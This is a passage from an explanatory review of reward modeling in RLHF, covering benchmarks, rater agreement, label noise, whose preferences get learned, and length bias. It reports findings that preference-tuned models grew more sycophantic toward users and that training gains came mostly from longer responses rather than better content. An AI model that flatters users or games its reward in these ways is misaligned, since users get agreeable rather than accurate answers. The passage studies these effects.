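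Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to address these problems. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores in six domains. The last column below gives the scores of the leading model at publication, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

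| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to favour | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The response that obeys a constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | The response that complies or refuses appropriately | 96.7 |
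| Focus | 495 | The response that stays on the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Every correct answer over every wrong one | 81.2 |

The Ties questions, such as one asking for a colour of the rainbow, have many right answers. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above "brown". If it scored "red" well above "green", it would train the policy to prefer one correct answer over another for no reason.

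Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Skywork's model, with only 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1, ahead of general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (76.5). A year later it was still near the top of the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), where it beat a 32-billion-parameter model that applied rubrics (82.3). Stanford AIMS Lab's page on *Reward Modeling* has results for 188 models and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. It isn't clear how well the strongest general models of late 2026 would judge on this benchmark, because even recent papers on reward models often compare theirs with judges from 2024.

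A benchmark is useful to a developer only if it predicts how well a reward model will perform in use. RewardBench 2 does this well for best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. This is perhaps unsurprising, since both tasks involve picking the best response from a small fixed set.

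The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The team ran PPO with 17 reward models and found that low benchmark scores identified the poor ones, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly. These were built on a different starting model from the policy's, or trained on a different kind of prompt from the PPO run's. The team recommends applying the recipe of a top reward model to one's own starting model instead of downloading the top reward model itself. Other benchmarks the team checked had the same weakness.

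These tests mostly use short answers, and long documents are harder to judge. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) has reward models judge research reports. One open 7-billion-parameter model picked the better of two reports 61% of the time and the best of four 52% of the time. It put all four in the right order only 24% of the time, though random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

### Alternatives to a single score

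Basic Bradley-Terry training does not use how strongly a rater preferred a response. Earlier fixes adjusted the loss by hand. For Llama 2, Meta experimented with a margin that keeps the loss high for a "significantly better" label unless the preferred response scores more than 3 points above the other. With that margin, the egg pair's gap of 1 would give a loss of 2.13 instead of 0.31. NVIDIA multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference. Other teams treated the strongest label as 95% certain and the weakest as 65%, so the loss is lowest at gaps of 2.9 and 0.6 respectively.

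Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that all these numbers are guesses. Their method, a form of ordinal regression, uses the data to learn where one label ends and the next begins. Suppose it learns that "about equal" covers score gaps between −0.5 and 0.5, that "slightly better" runs from there to 1.5, and that "much better" starts at 1.5. Because raters are inconsistent, the model gives each label a probability. For a gap of 1, it would predict "much better" 38% of the time, "slightly better" 24%, "about equal" 20%, and a preference for the other response 18%. Because "about equal" has its own range, the method can train on ties. On new comparisons, the predicted strength was within one level of the rater's about 85% of the time. On standard benchmarks, the method matched or beat the hand-tuned fixes.

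*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* changes the output as well. Its reward model gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities the language model already assigns to those digits as the next token. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. If A gets a 7 with 60% probability and a 5 with 40%, and B gets a 6 or a 4 with equal probability, A wins 80% of the time. Bradley-Terry is a special case in which the ratings are continuous and their distribution always has the same shape.

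With the same 32-billion-parameter starting model, this method beat the Bradley-Terry loss by 1.1% to 2.1% across benchmarks. The team also labelled responses as good, normal or bad and trained the model to put its probability in the matching part of the scale. The model then mostly gave good responses 7 to 9 and bad ones 1 to 3, so a score could be interpreted without comparing it to another. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. This training needs extra labels, and the team suspects that results on some benchmarks didn't improve because its labels were rough and largely AI-made.

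A reward model can also estimate the uncertainty in its scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of doing this. One is to train several scoring layers on the same network and measure how much their scores differ. If the egg answers score 1.2 and 0.2, each plus or minus 0.3, the probability that a rater prefers the first lies between 60% and 83%. Developers can use such ranges to penalise responses with uncertain scores, or to choose which pairs to send to raters. In the paper's comparison, model size and the choice of starting model had the greatest effect on how well the methods worked.

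In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) have the model generate many possible scores for each response, by the same process that image generators use to turn random noise into a picture. The spread of scores can have several peaks, which is meant to capture disagreement among raters. It can also help identify comparisons the model is likely to get wrong. When the model skipped the 30% of comparisons it was least sure about, its accuracy on the rest rose by 5 to 7 points on one benchmark.

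The improvement in ordinary accuracy is harder to judge. The diffusion model averaged 66.2 over a group of benchmarks, against 62.3 for a single-score model trained on the same data. More than half of that difference came from one benchmark, and the diffusion model was slightly behind on RewardBench 2. It also reused the network of an older single-score model that had averaged 64.3 on its own. Skywork's 2024 reward model scored 71.8 on RewardBench 2, and its successor scored 84.1. Both are built on Llama 3.1 8B and give a single score. They differ in more than the amount of training data, but so far better data and training have improved reward models more than new kinds of output have.

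## How much do raters agree, and are their answers real preferences?

Two people who compare the same pair of responses often pick different ones, and this limits what a reward model can learn from either. Inter-rater agreement is how often two raters give the same label to the same comparison. Raters who chose between two responses at random would agree 50% of the time. The best-known studies of text report agreement rates between about 55% and 80%.

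### Agreement rates

In a 2020 study of summaries, Stiennon and colleagues measured how often raters agreed with the researchers who had trained them. On pairs of summaries from one small model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Even the researchers, who had written the instructions, disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the pairs. The real rate was probably a little higher, because the team left out comparisons where either person was indifferent.

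Agreement depended heavily on which summaries were being compared. Researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary was human-written and the other came from a model trained by imitation, but only about 65% of the time when both came from the same policy after reinforcement learning. On-policy data consists largely of such pairs, so the labels developers most want are among the least consistent. When the researchers discussed comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Many disagreements may therefore come from something one person missed, although people who talk a choice over may also defer to each other.

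Agreement is lower on HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's 2022 project. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's raters 63% of the time. In two later studies, online participants relabelled samples of the data. They matched the original labels 59% of the time in the study by de Langis and colleagues, and 50 people in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) matched them 56% of the time. The original raters had an advantage because they were judging replies in conversations they had written themselves.

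| Data | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Rater and researcher | 77% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Two researchers | 73% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 (training data) | Two raters | 72% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two raters | about 73% |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | Rater and researcher | 63% |
| HH-RLHF, relabelled by de Langis and colleagues | New rater and original label | 59% |
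| HH-RLHF, relabelled by Wu | New rater and original label | 56% |

Raw agreement rates are hard to compare across tasks, because people agree by chance more often when they have fewer options. Lian and colleagues found 77% agreement on pass/fail judgements of videos and 55% on comparisons. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for pass/fail and 0.35 for comparisons. These figures imply that random answers would have agreed about 55% of the time on the first task and 30% on the second. Pass/fail judgements were still more consistent after the correction, but the gap was smaller.

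Newer datasets often have several labels per pair, which should make agreement easier to study, but filtering can hide disagreement. NVIDIA discards pairs whose labels are too far apart, so agreement on the remaining pairs overstates how often its raters agreed. Wu cites earlier research in which preferences diverged on over 30% of examples for systematic reasons, and some of this divergence reflects differences in what people value.

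### What an agreement rate implies

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, and that each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two equally reliable raters make independent errors and agree 75% of the time, each is right about 85% of the time. A perfect judge would then match a single rater's label only 85% of the time, so a reward model that scored 85% on such labels would be doing as well as a perfect judge. For HH-RLHF, if researchers and raters were equally reliable, their 63% agreement means that each was right about 75% of the time. The accuracies of 67% to 74% that Anthropic reported for its reward model look much better compared with a maximum of about 75% than with 100%.

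The summarisation study allows a rough check of this arithmetic. If raters agree 72% of the time, each should be right about 83% of the time, and a majority vote of three should be right 92% of the time. That majority should agree with a researcher who is as reliable as a single rater on 78% of comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common of three labels, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

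The result would be different if the errors were concentrated on hard pairs. Suppose half the pairs are obvious and raters choose more or less at random on the other half. They still agree 75% of the time, but even a perfect judge matches a rater's label only 75% of the time, and a majority of three does no better. The improvement in the summarisation study suggests that most of its disagreements didn't come from random choices. Raters may also share errors, and if most of them make the same plausible mistake, agreement rises even though accuracy falls.

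Noise also makes preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose that 90% of people prefer response A, but 20% of the labels get flipped at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05. Random flips pull every preference towards 50% by the same proportion, so A still scores higher if there are enough labels. For close comparisons, a label with error rate e carries about (1 − 2e)² as much information as one that is always correct. At a 20% error rate that is 0.36, so a developer needs nearly three times as many labels to find out which response people prefer.

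Wu tested the effect on real reward models by flipping labels in HH-RLHF and training two small language models on the result. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved with 16% of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% flipped. A developer who watched only accuracy could easily miss the damage. HH-RLHF's labels were noisy before Wu changed any of them, so the true error rates were higher than these percentages.

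The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Flipping the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Since raters disagree most on close pairs, Wu argues that random flips understate the harm done by real errors.

### Are the public datasets full of errors?

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the noise in five public datasets, including 39% for HH-RLHF and 3.6% for the original HelpSteer. If these were error rates, HH-RLHF would be close to worthless and HelpSteer almost free of errors.

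The estimates come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding mislabelled data. The general method is to train a classifier to predict the labels, then flag examples where it confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. The noise estimate is the share of examples flagged. A flag therefore means the label is surprising given the rest of the data. The rater may have made a mistake, noticed something the classifier can't detect, or had an unusual but sincere preference.

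Another problem with HH-RLHF is that it records only which of two responses is better, whereas Pan and colleagues worked with single responses labelled good or bad. Their count of 321,600 examples is twice the dataset's number of training pairs, so they probably labelled every chosen response good and every rejected one bad. But a rater can correctly choose the better of two poor responses, or reject the worse of two excellent ones, and a classifier that judged both responses correctly would then disagree with the labels. HelpSteer's raters scored each response separately, so its labels fit this method much better.

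The agreement rates suggest a lower figure for HH-RLHF. If each person was right about 75% of the time, roughly a quarter of the labels are wrong. HelpSteer's 3.6% doesn't prove that its data is clean either, because Cleanlab can't flag mistakes that raters make consistently. The classifier learns to make them too.

### Do raters have a preference to report?

The calculations so far rest on the assumption that each label reflects a right answer, or at least a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that often it doesn't. They draw on decades of survey research, starting with a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. In that study, people asked the same question months apart gave nearly random answers on several issues, which suggested that many had no opinion but answered anyway.

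Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference to report. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A measurement artefact comes from a flaw in the task or a careless reading of it. A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes and stays reasonably stable. The researchers looked for all four in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and found 44 cases where someone had rated exactly the same exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart.

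| Type | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hello", answered with a standard greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
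| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with the user about insurrection leaders, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of these cases, but the team chose the cases because they were inconsistent, so the figure doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also relies on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. Non-attitudes are also easy to find in greetings such as "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and a developer loses little if raters have no firm view on those.

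The paper proposes four tests of a rater's consistency: showing the same item again later, rewording it, swapping the order of the responses, and asking about several items that involve the same value. None of these would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader, because that rater's answers would still be consistent.

For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. The test compared each rater's scores on three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had judged equivalent. The two scores differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a more technical request for much the same thing. On average,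 raters scored the first version 15 points higher. They may have been reacting to surface wording, as the team argues, or they may have thought the second version sounded more like an engineering question.

Both datasets use scores, but earlier studies found that comparisons are easier to make consistently. A rater who scores the same answer 54 one day and 87 the next might still prefer it to a bad alternative both times. The paper acknowledges that many judgements between clearly better and worse responses are probably stable. Its main concern is judgements about harm, politics and other questions of value.

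### Does removing inconsistent raters change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent half of PluriHarms raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five raters, drawn from either all the raters or only the more consistent half, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The more consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so treating all raters equally makes the verdicts more permissive.

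The 18.6% figure may overstate the effect of filtering. The paper's appendix lists 17 prompts that flip when only the more consistent half of raters judges them, and another 11 that flip when only the less consistent half does. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 18.6% looks like the share for both groups combined. If so, filtering out the less consistent half would flip about 11% of prompts.

A bigger problem is that the measure of inconsistency doesn't test whether anyone changed their mind about the same prompt. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A rater who scores every privacy prompt as harmful therefore looks more consistent than one who distinguishes a question about how schools keep records from a request for pupils' personal details, though the second rater may be more careful. This could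 also explain part of the link with harm scores, because someone who condemns a whole theme gives higher scores than someone who makes exceptions. The team leaves open whether filtering on this measure would produce a better reward model.

### Can an unstable choice still be useful?

People can be vague about their own choices. Wu had 50 participants compare 20 pairs of AI responses each and explain every choice. For four of the 20 pairs, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, when shown the muddled answer they had rejected, praised its "specific and accurate information".

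The swap came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Some participants described the swap in a later questionnaire, so they may have noticed it without objecting. The experiment casts more doubt on written justifications like those NVIDIA collects, because a fluent reason isn't good evidence that a rater made a considered choice.

The main reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that preferences don't have to be stable to be useful. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, and the Bradley-Terry model is designed to learn from such probabilities. They accept this for constructed preferences that vary because raters weigh legitimate considerations differently. But they object that the model can't distinguish these from non-attitudes, or from choices that depend on wording and presentation order.

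The most serious problem is when raters' answers consistently follow something irrelevant. The reward model then learns to score that instead, and more labels of the same kind only reinforce the error. Random answers from raters with no preference are less harmful because they weaken the signal without biasing it.

There is good evidence that the labels contain real signal overall. InstructGPT's advantage held up with raters who had produced none of its training data. To check whether raters' standards drifted, Stiennon and colleagues repeated one type of comparison in most batches of work, between human-written summaries and summaries from an imitation-trained model. The share of choices going each way stayed roughly constant, although individual answers can be unstable even when the average barely moves. Summaries and everyday instructions are also fairly concrete tasks, so these results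 are weaker evidence about judgements of harm or political neutrality.

### How much do the remedies help?

The simplest remedy is to collect more labels on each pair. In the summarisation study, using three labels per pair raised agreement with researchers by five percentage points, but the team usually collected only one so that it could cover more pairs. Covering more pairs is more efficient for training. If each rater is right 83% of the time, single labels on three different pairs are worth about 1.3 error-free labels in total, while a majority vote of three on one pair is worth about 0.7. Repeated labels make more sense for test sets, where the developer needs the right answer to each item.

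Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than others but still worth including, and that removing the raters who agreed least with researchers brought no improvement. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that aiming for maximum agreement may leave comparisons from which a model can learn only superficial things. The easiest way to get raters to agree is to show them pairs with obvious differences, which a good reward model can already judge.

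Showing raters some items a second time is a cheap way to check for random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but too few to separate raters with similar consistency. A rater who is really 80% consistent could easily score 70% or 90% on 20 repeats.

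Noise-robust training changes the loss and leaves the labels as they are. In the simplest version, the developer estimates the share of flipped labels and builds it into the prediction. If 20% are flipped and the reward model predicts that 90% of people prefer A, then 74% of labels should favour A. Training compares the labels with 74%, so the model can learn the full reward gap of 2.2 between the two answers instead of 1.05. This works well when errors are equally likely on every pair, but in practice they are more likely on some pairs than on others.

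Pan and colleagues try to find individual labelling errors. Their method compares each label with the labels on responses of similar meaning, and training can then ignore a set share of the worst-fitting labels. They tested it by flipping 20% of the labels in three fairly clean datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, the mean squared error was 0.089 with ordinary training, 0.083 with a simple correction for flipped labels and 0.057 with their method. The gains were smaller when they used the reward models to train a policy. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the share of safe responses to adversarial prompts rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on one benchmark and from 21.7% to 26.8% on another.

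Labels flipped at random are probably easier to find than real mistakes, because they are more likely to contradict similar examples. The method also assumes that similar responses deserve similar scores, so it might ignore the label of a rater who spots one wrong number in an otherwise excellent answer.

Another option is to replace the contested labels. For video generation, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, trained a scoring model on videos that four raters had scored almost identically, then used it to rescore the rest. Training three video generators with the revised scores raised their average results on seven quality measures by 1.4 to 2.1 points out of 100. But the scoring model was trained only on easy cases, and rescoring removes the disagreement between raters whether it came from carelessness or from taste.

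De Langis and colleagues suggest using raters' reading patterns to flag labels given with low confidence. But the link between reading and agreement is weak. Pairs of raters who disagreed took an average of 338 milliseconds per word, against 315 for pairs who agreed, and that difference is far too small to show whether any one label is reliable. The team hasn't yet tested whether a reward model trained with this information does better.

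## Whose preferences does a reward model learn?

Even careful raters would sometimes disagree, because people want different things from a chatbot. A reward model still has to give each response a single score. Whose preferences that score reflects depends on who the raters are and how training combines their choices.

### Who the raters have been

The most detailed public records are from 2020 to 2022. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed InstructGPT's roughly 40 raters, and 19 replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Bai and colleagues give figures for a different population, Anthropic's raters, covering 28 "select" workers and 115 general ones. About 82% of the general group and 68% of the select group were white, and 25 of the 28 select workers were under 45.

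For a related project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic compared 324 US crowdworkers with census data. Of these workers, 79% were white, close to the national figure of 75.8%, but 66% had a degree, twice the national rate.

A rater's background is only one influence on the labels. The InstructGPT researchers wrote the instructions, ruled on difficult cases and hired raters partly for agreeing with them, so the labels also reflect the researchers' preferences. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

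There seem to be no comparable figures for the raters behind current frontier models. In a paragraph on crowd workers in its Claude Opus 4.8 system card, reproduced by ConductAtlas, Anthropic promises fair pay and safe workplaces but doesn't say who the workers are. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025, found that academic researchers also substantially underreported annotators' demographic details.

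### What happens when everyone's labels are pooled

Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones. The Bradley-Terry model fits a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of short answers. It would fit the same gap if the 40% barely cared, because the labels record which answer each rater preferred but not how strongly. If getting the preferred length is worth 1 point to each person in the majority and 5 to each person in the minority, long answers would do over three times as much good in total as short ones.

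Reinforcement learning then magnifies the gap. If the reference model writes short and long answers equally often, the best policy writes short ones 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. Training with β = 1 isn't much better for the minority, because the policy gives long answers at random rather than to the people who want them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard reward-model training ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each option by its average share of the vote against each of the others. With more than two options, the majority's first choice can lose under this rule. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can assign any scores.

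Suppose the developer adds a very long answer to the example. From best to worst, the 60% rank the answers short, long, very long, while the 40% rank them long, very long, short.

| Answer | Against short | Against long | Against very long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Very long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long answer now scores highest, although 60% of raters prefer the short one to anything else. The fitted model puts the long answer about 0.3 above the short one and predicts that 58% of raters prefer long to short, when only 40% do. The raters' preferences haven't changed, and the developer has only added an answer that is nobody's favourite, so the choice of responses to compare can decide which one the model scores highest.

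Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer very long answers to long ones, the long answer's average would fall to 40% and the short answer would win. Paid raters judging strangers' prompts have little to gain from misreporting, but users who organised to influence a chatbot's politics might have more.

### When the reason for a choice is hidden

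Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university applications, and its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms students who need the money.

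If the reward model could average how much each answer is worth to each person, it would favour mentioning the grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They did find that standard training normally still ranks the options correctly by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences isn't always an improvement, since it could mean catering to the most extreme people.

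Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. Anthropic's raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both sets isn't given the criterion used for each pair. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time. Training only on harmlessness labels cut this to 4%, but the model then did no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time.

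### Datasets built to measure the differences

Most preference datasets don't record who chose what, so nobody can check whether groups of raters differ. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including census-matched samples from the UK and the US. Participants described themselves and how they thought an AI should behave. They then had up to six conversations each, a third of them on controversial subjects and a third on things that mattered to them personally. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated the answers on a slider without guidelines on what makes an answer good.

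Model rankings depended on who did the rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, so chance may account for some of these differences. The finding that no model suited most people is more robust. Even the most popular model in the US sample would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others picked at random.

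Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting small groups choose one model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the US sample seemed higher than when a representative group of 100 Americans did, but non-white participants were worse off. PRISM is limited in that all its participants spoke English and its models date from 2023.

The raters in PRISM could only choose among the answers the models gave them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose among answers to everyday prompts. The team selected answers that reflected different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and added an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model.

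People's preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 leading models gave English answers that leaned almost entirely towards secular values and individual self-expression. These answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. The main analysis excluded cases where someone picked the ordinary Llama answer, so 41% may understate how content people are with typical responses.

This sameness among candidate responses limits what raters can teach a model. If a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, raters' choices can't show this difference. Only 15% of sets of four responses sampled in the usual way included one with traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", 60% of sets did.

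In training experiments, models learned to favour a chosen set of values far better from the more varied candidates. They beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with close to half for models trained on less varied candidates. An LLM judge chose the preferred answers, so the experiments test whether the method can teach a model such preferences, rather than whether people like the results. The need for variety is also in tension with using on-policy data, which tends to be less varied.

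The team used the more varied candidates to collect a public dataset, Community Alignment, from paid raters in the same five countries.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Comparisons per rater (median) | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with at least ten raters | None | 2,582 |

The last row matters most for studying disagreement because when ten people judge the same answers, researchers can see how their opinions differ without guessing from similar prompts.

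### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model that gives each response a single score can give two answers the same score whether they are nearly identical or raters strongly disagree about which is better. One remedy is for the model to predict a range of scores for each response, with a wider range where people disagree. This spread remains as labels accumulate, unlike uncertainty caused by too little data.

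Using the pooled Anthropic data, Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises answers that are preferred in some labels and rejected in others. In their better version, the jailbreak failure rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since the same model had a jailbreak failure rate of 32%, worse than the standard model's, when judged by its average score. They didn't use these scores to train a chatbot.

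Comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread, because doubling every average score and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding two labels per response, for whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1 and scores follow a bell curve. If a response clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time, its average score is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If it clears the low bar only 69% of the time and the high bar still 50% of the time, its average is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2.

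The method improved reward models and the policies trained on them across four datasets with split votes. However, Fang and colleagues took the extra labels from other reward models and LLM judges, so the scale for human disagreement was partly set by machine ratings. The spread of scores also doesn't show who disagrees or whose view should prevail. Scoring an answer by the bottom of its range gives objectors something close to a veto, which makes sense for bomb-making instructions but could make answers on religion or politics very bland.

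### A separate model for each person

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group or user, or tune the policy directly on each person's choices. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested direct tuning with 530 of the original PRISM participants two years later. The researchers trained one version of a small Llama model on everyone's PRISM ratings and another that also learned a short numerical code for each user. Participants compared these blind with the untuned model and with models that had a written profile of the user in the prompt.

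After one response, participants chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the untuned one 22.0% and the one with a written profile 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the personalised model only about 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on varied people's preferences rather than from tailoring the model to each person. A typical participant had supplied few comparisons, so more data per person might widen the gap. Checking first that each person's preferences are stable, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would also help.

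Both tuned models were more sycophantic than the others and did more to build a relationship with the user, and participants tended to reward these traits. Flattery therefore isn't limited to personalised models, but information about a user's views gives a model more to flatter. A personalised model might also entrench those views by repeatedly giving the user agreeable answers, though ratings collected within an hour can't show whether that happens.

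### Voting rules and written principles

Training on pooled labels already works like an election, so a developer could choose the voting rule deliberately. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, describes many such rules. A rule that protects the worst-off group would pick long answers in the original example with two options, because the minority would lose 5 points each with short answers, while the majority would lose only 1 each with long ones. But someone has to define the groups and measure those points, and ordinary preference labels don't contain that information. The rule can also let a small group with extreme demands control the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suggest the more limited step of giving extra weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group.

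Written principles are an alternative to counting raters' votes on every answer. Ouyang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who proposed looking for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. People can read a principle, which makes it easier to contest than the combined taste of 40 contractors. But somebody still has to write the principles and decide what they mean in a particular case. Bai and colleagues suggested that an independent body with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could collect preference data, with a wider range of people involved in its decisions. A similar body could write and interpret principles.

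### The case for one standard

People agree on some preferences much more than others. PRISM participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. When asked whether an AI should reflect their own values, they averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. A correct answer about how long boiled eggs keep is better for users even if they hoped for a different one. Preferences can conflict with other people's interests, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that models tailored to different groups would still affect people outside those groups. A single standard is also easier to inspect, because an auditor can test one model but not millions of personal versions.

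These arguments are strong for facts and safety but weak for length and tone, where the 40% who prefer long answers could have them without affecting anyone else. A developer could therefore set the same rules on facts and safety for everyone and let users adjust length and tone. That still wouldn't settle how to reply to someone who is grieving, because whether to mention faith is neither a question of fact nor just a matter of style.

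## What do raters reward by mistake?

People who want very different things from a chatbot can still misjudge its answers in the same way. Hiring more raters cancels out random errors, but it makes a shared bias look like a clear preference. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is longer and each rater has a 60% chance of picking the longer one. A majority of five raters will pick it 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 will pick it about 98% of the time.

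### Length and formatting

Longer answers are often better because they have room for details and caveats that the user needs, so it is hard to tell how much of raters' preference for them is a mistake. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how far RLHF relied on length by training 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. The first, WebGPT, contains human raters' choices between answers to general questions. The second, Stack, treats the more upvoted of two answers on technical question-and-answer sites as the preferred one. In the third, RLCD, a model wrote both replies, the worse one under instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

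The team grouped responses by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the reward model's scores within each band before and after PPO. If training had improved the content, scores should have risen within the bands. On WebGPT they barely rose, and 98% of the overall gain came from writing longer responses.

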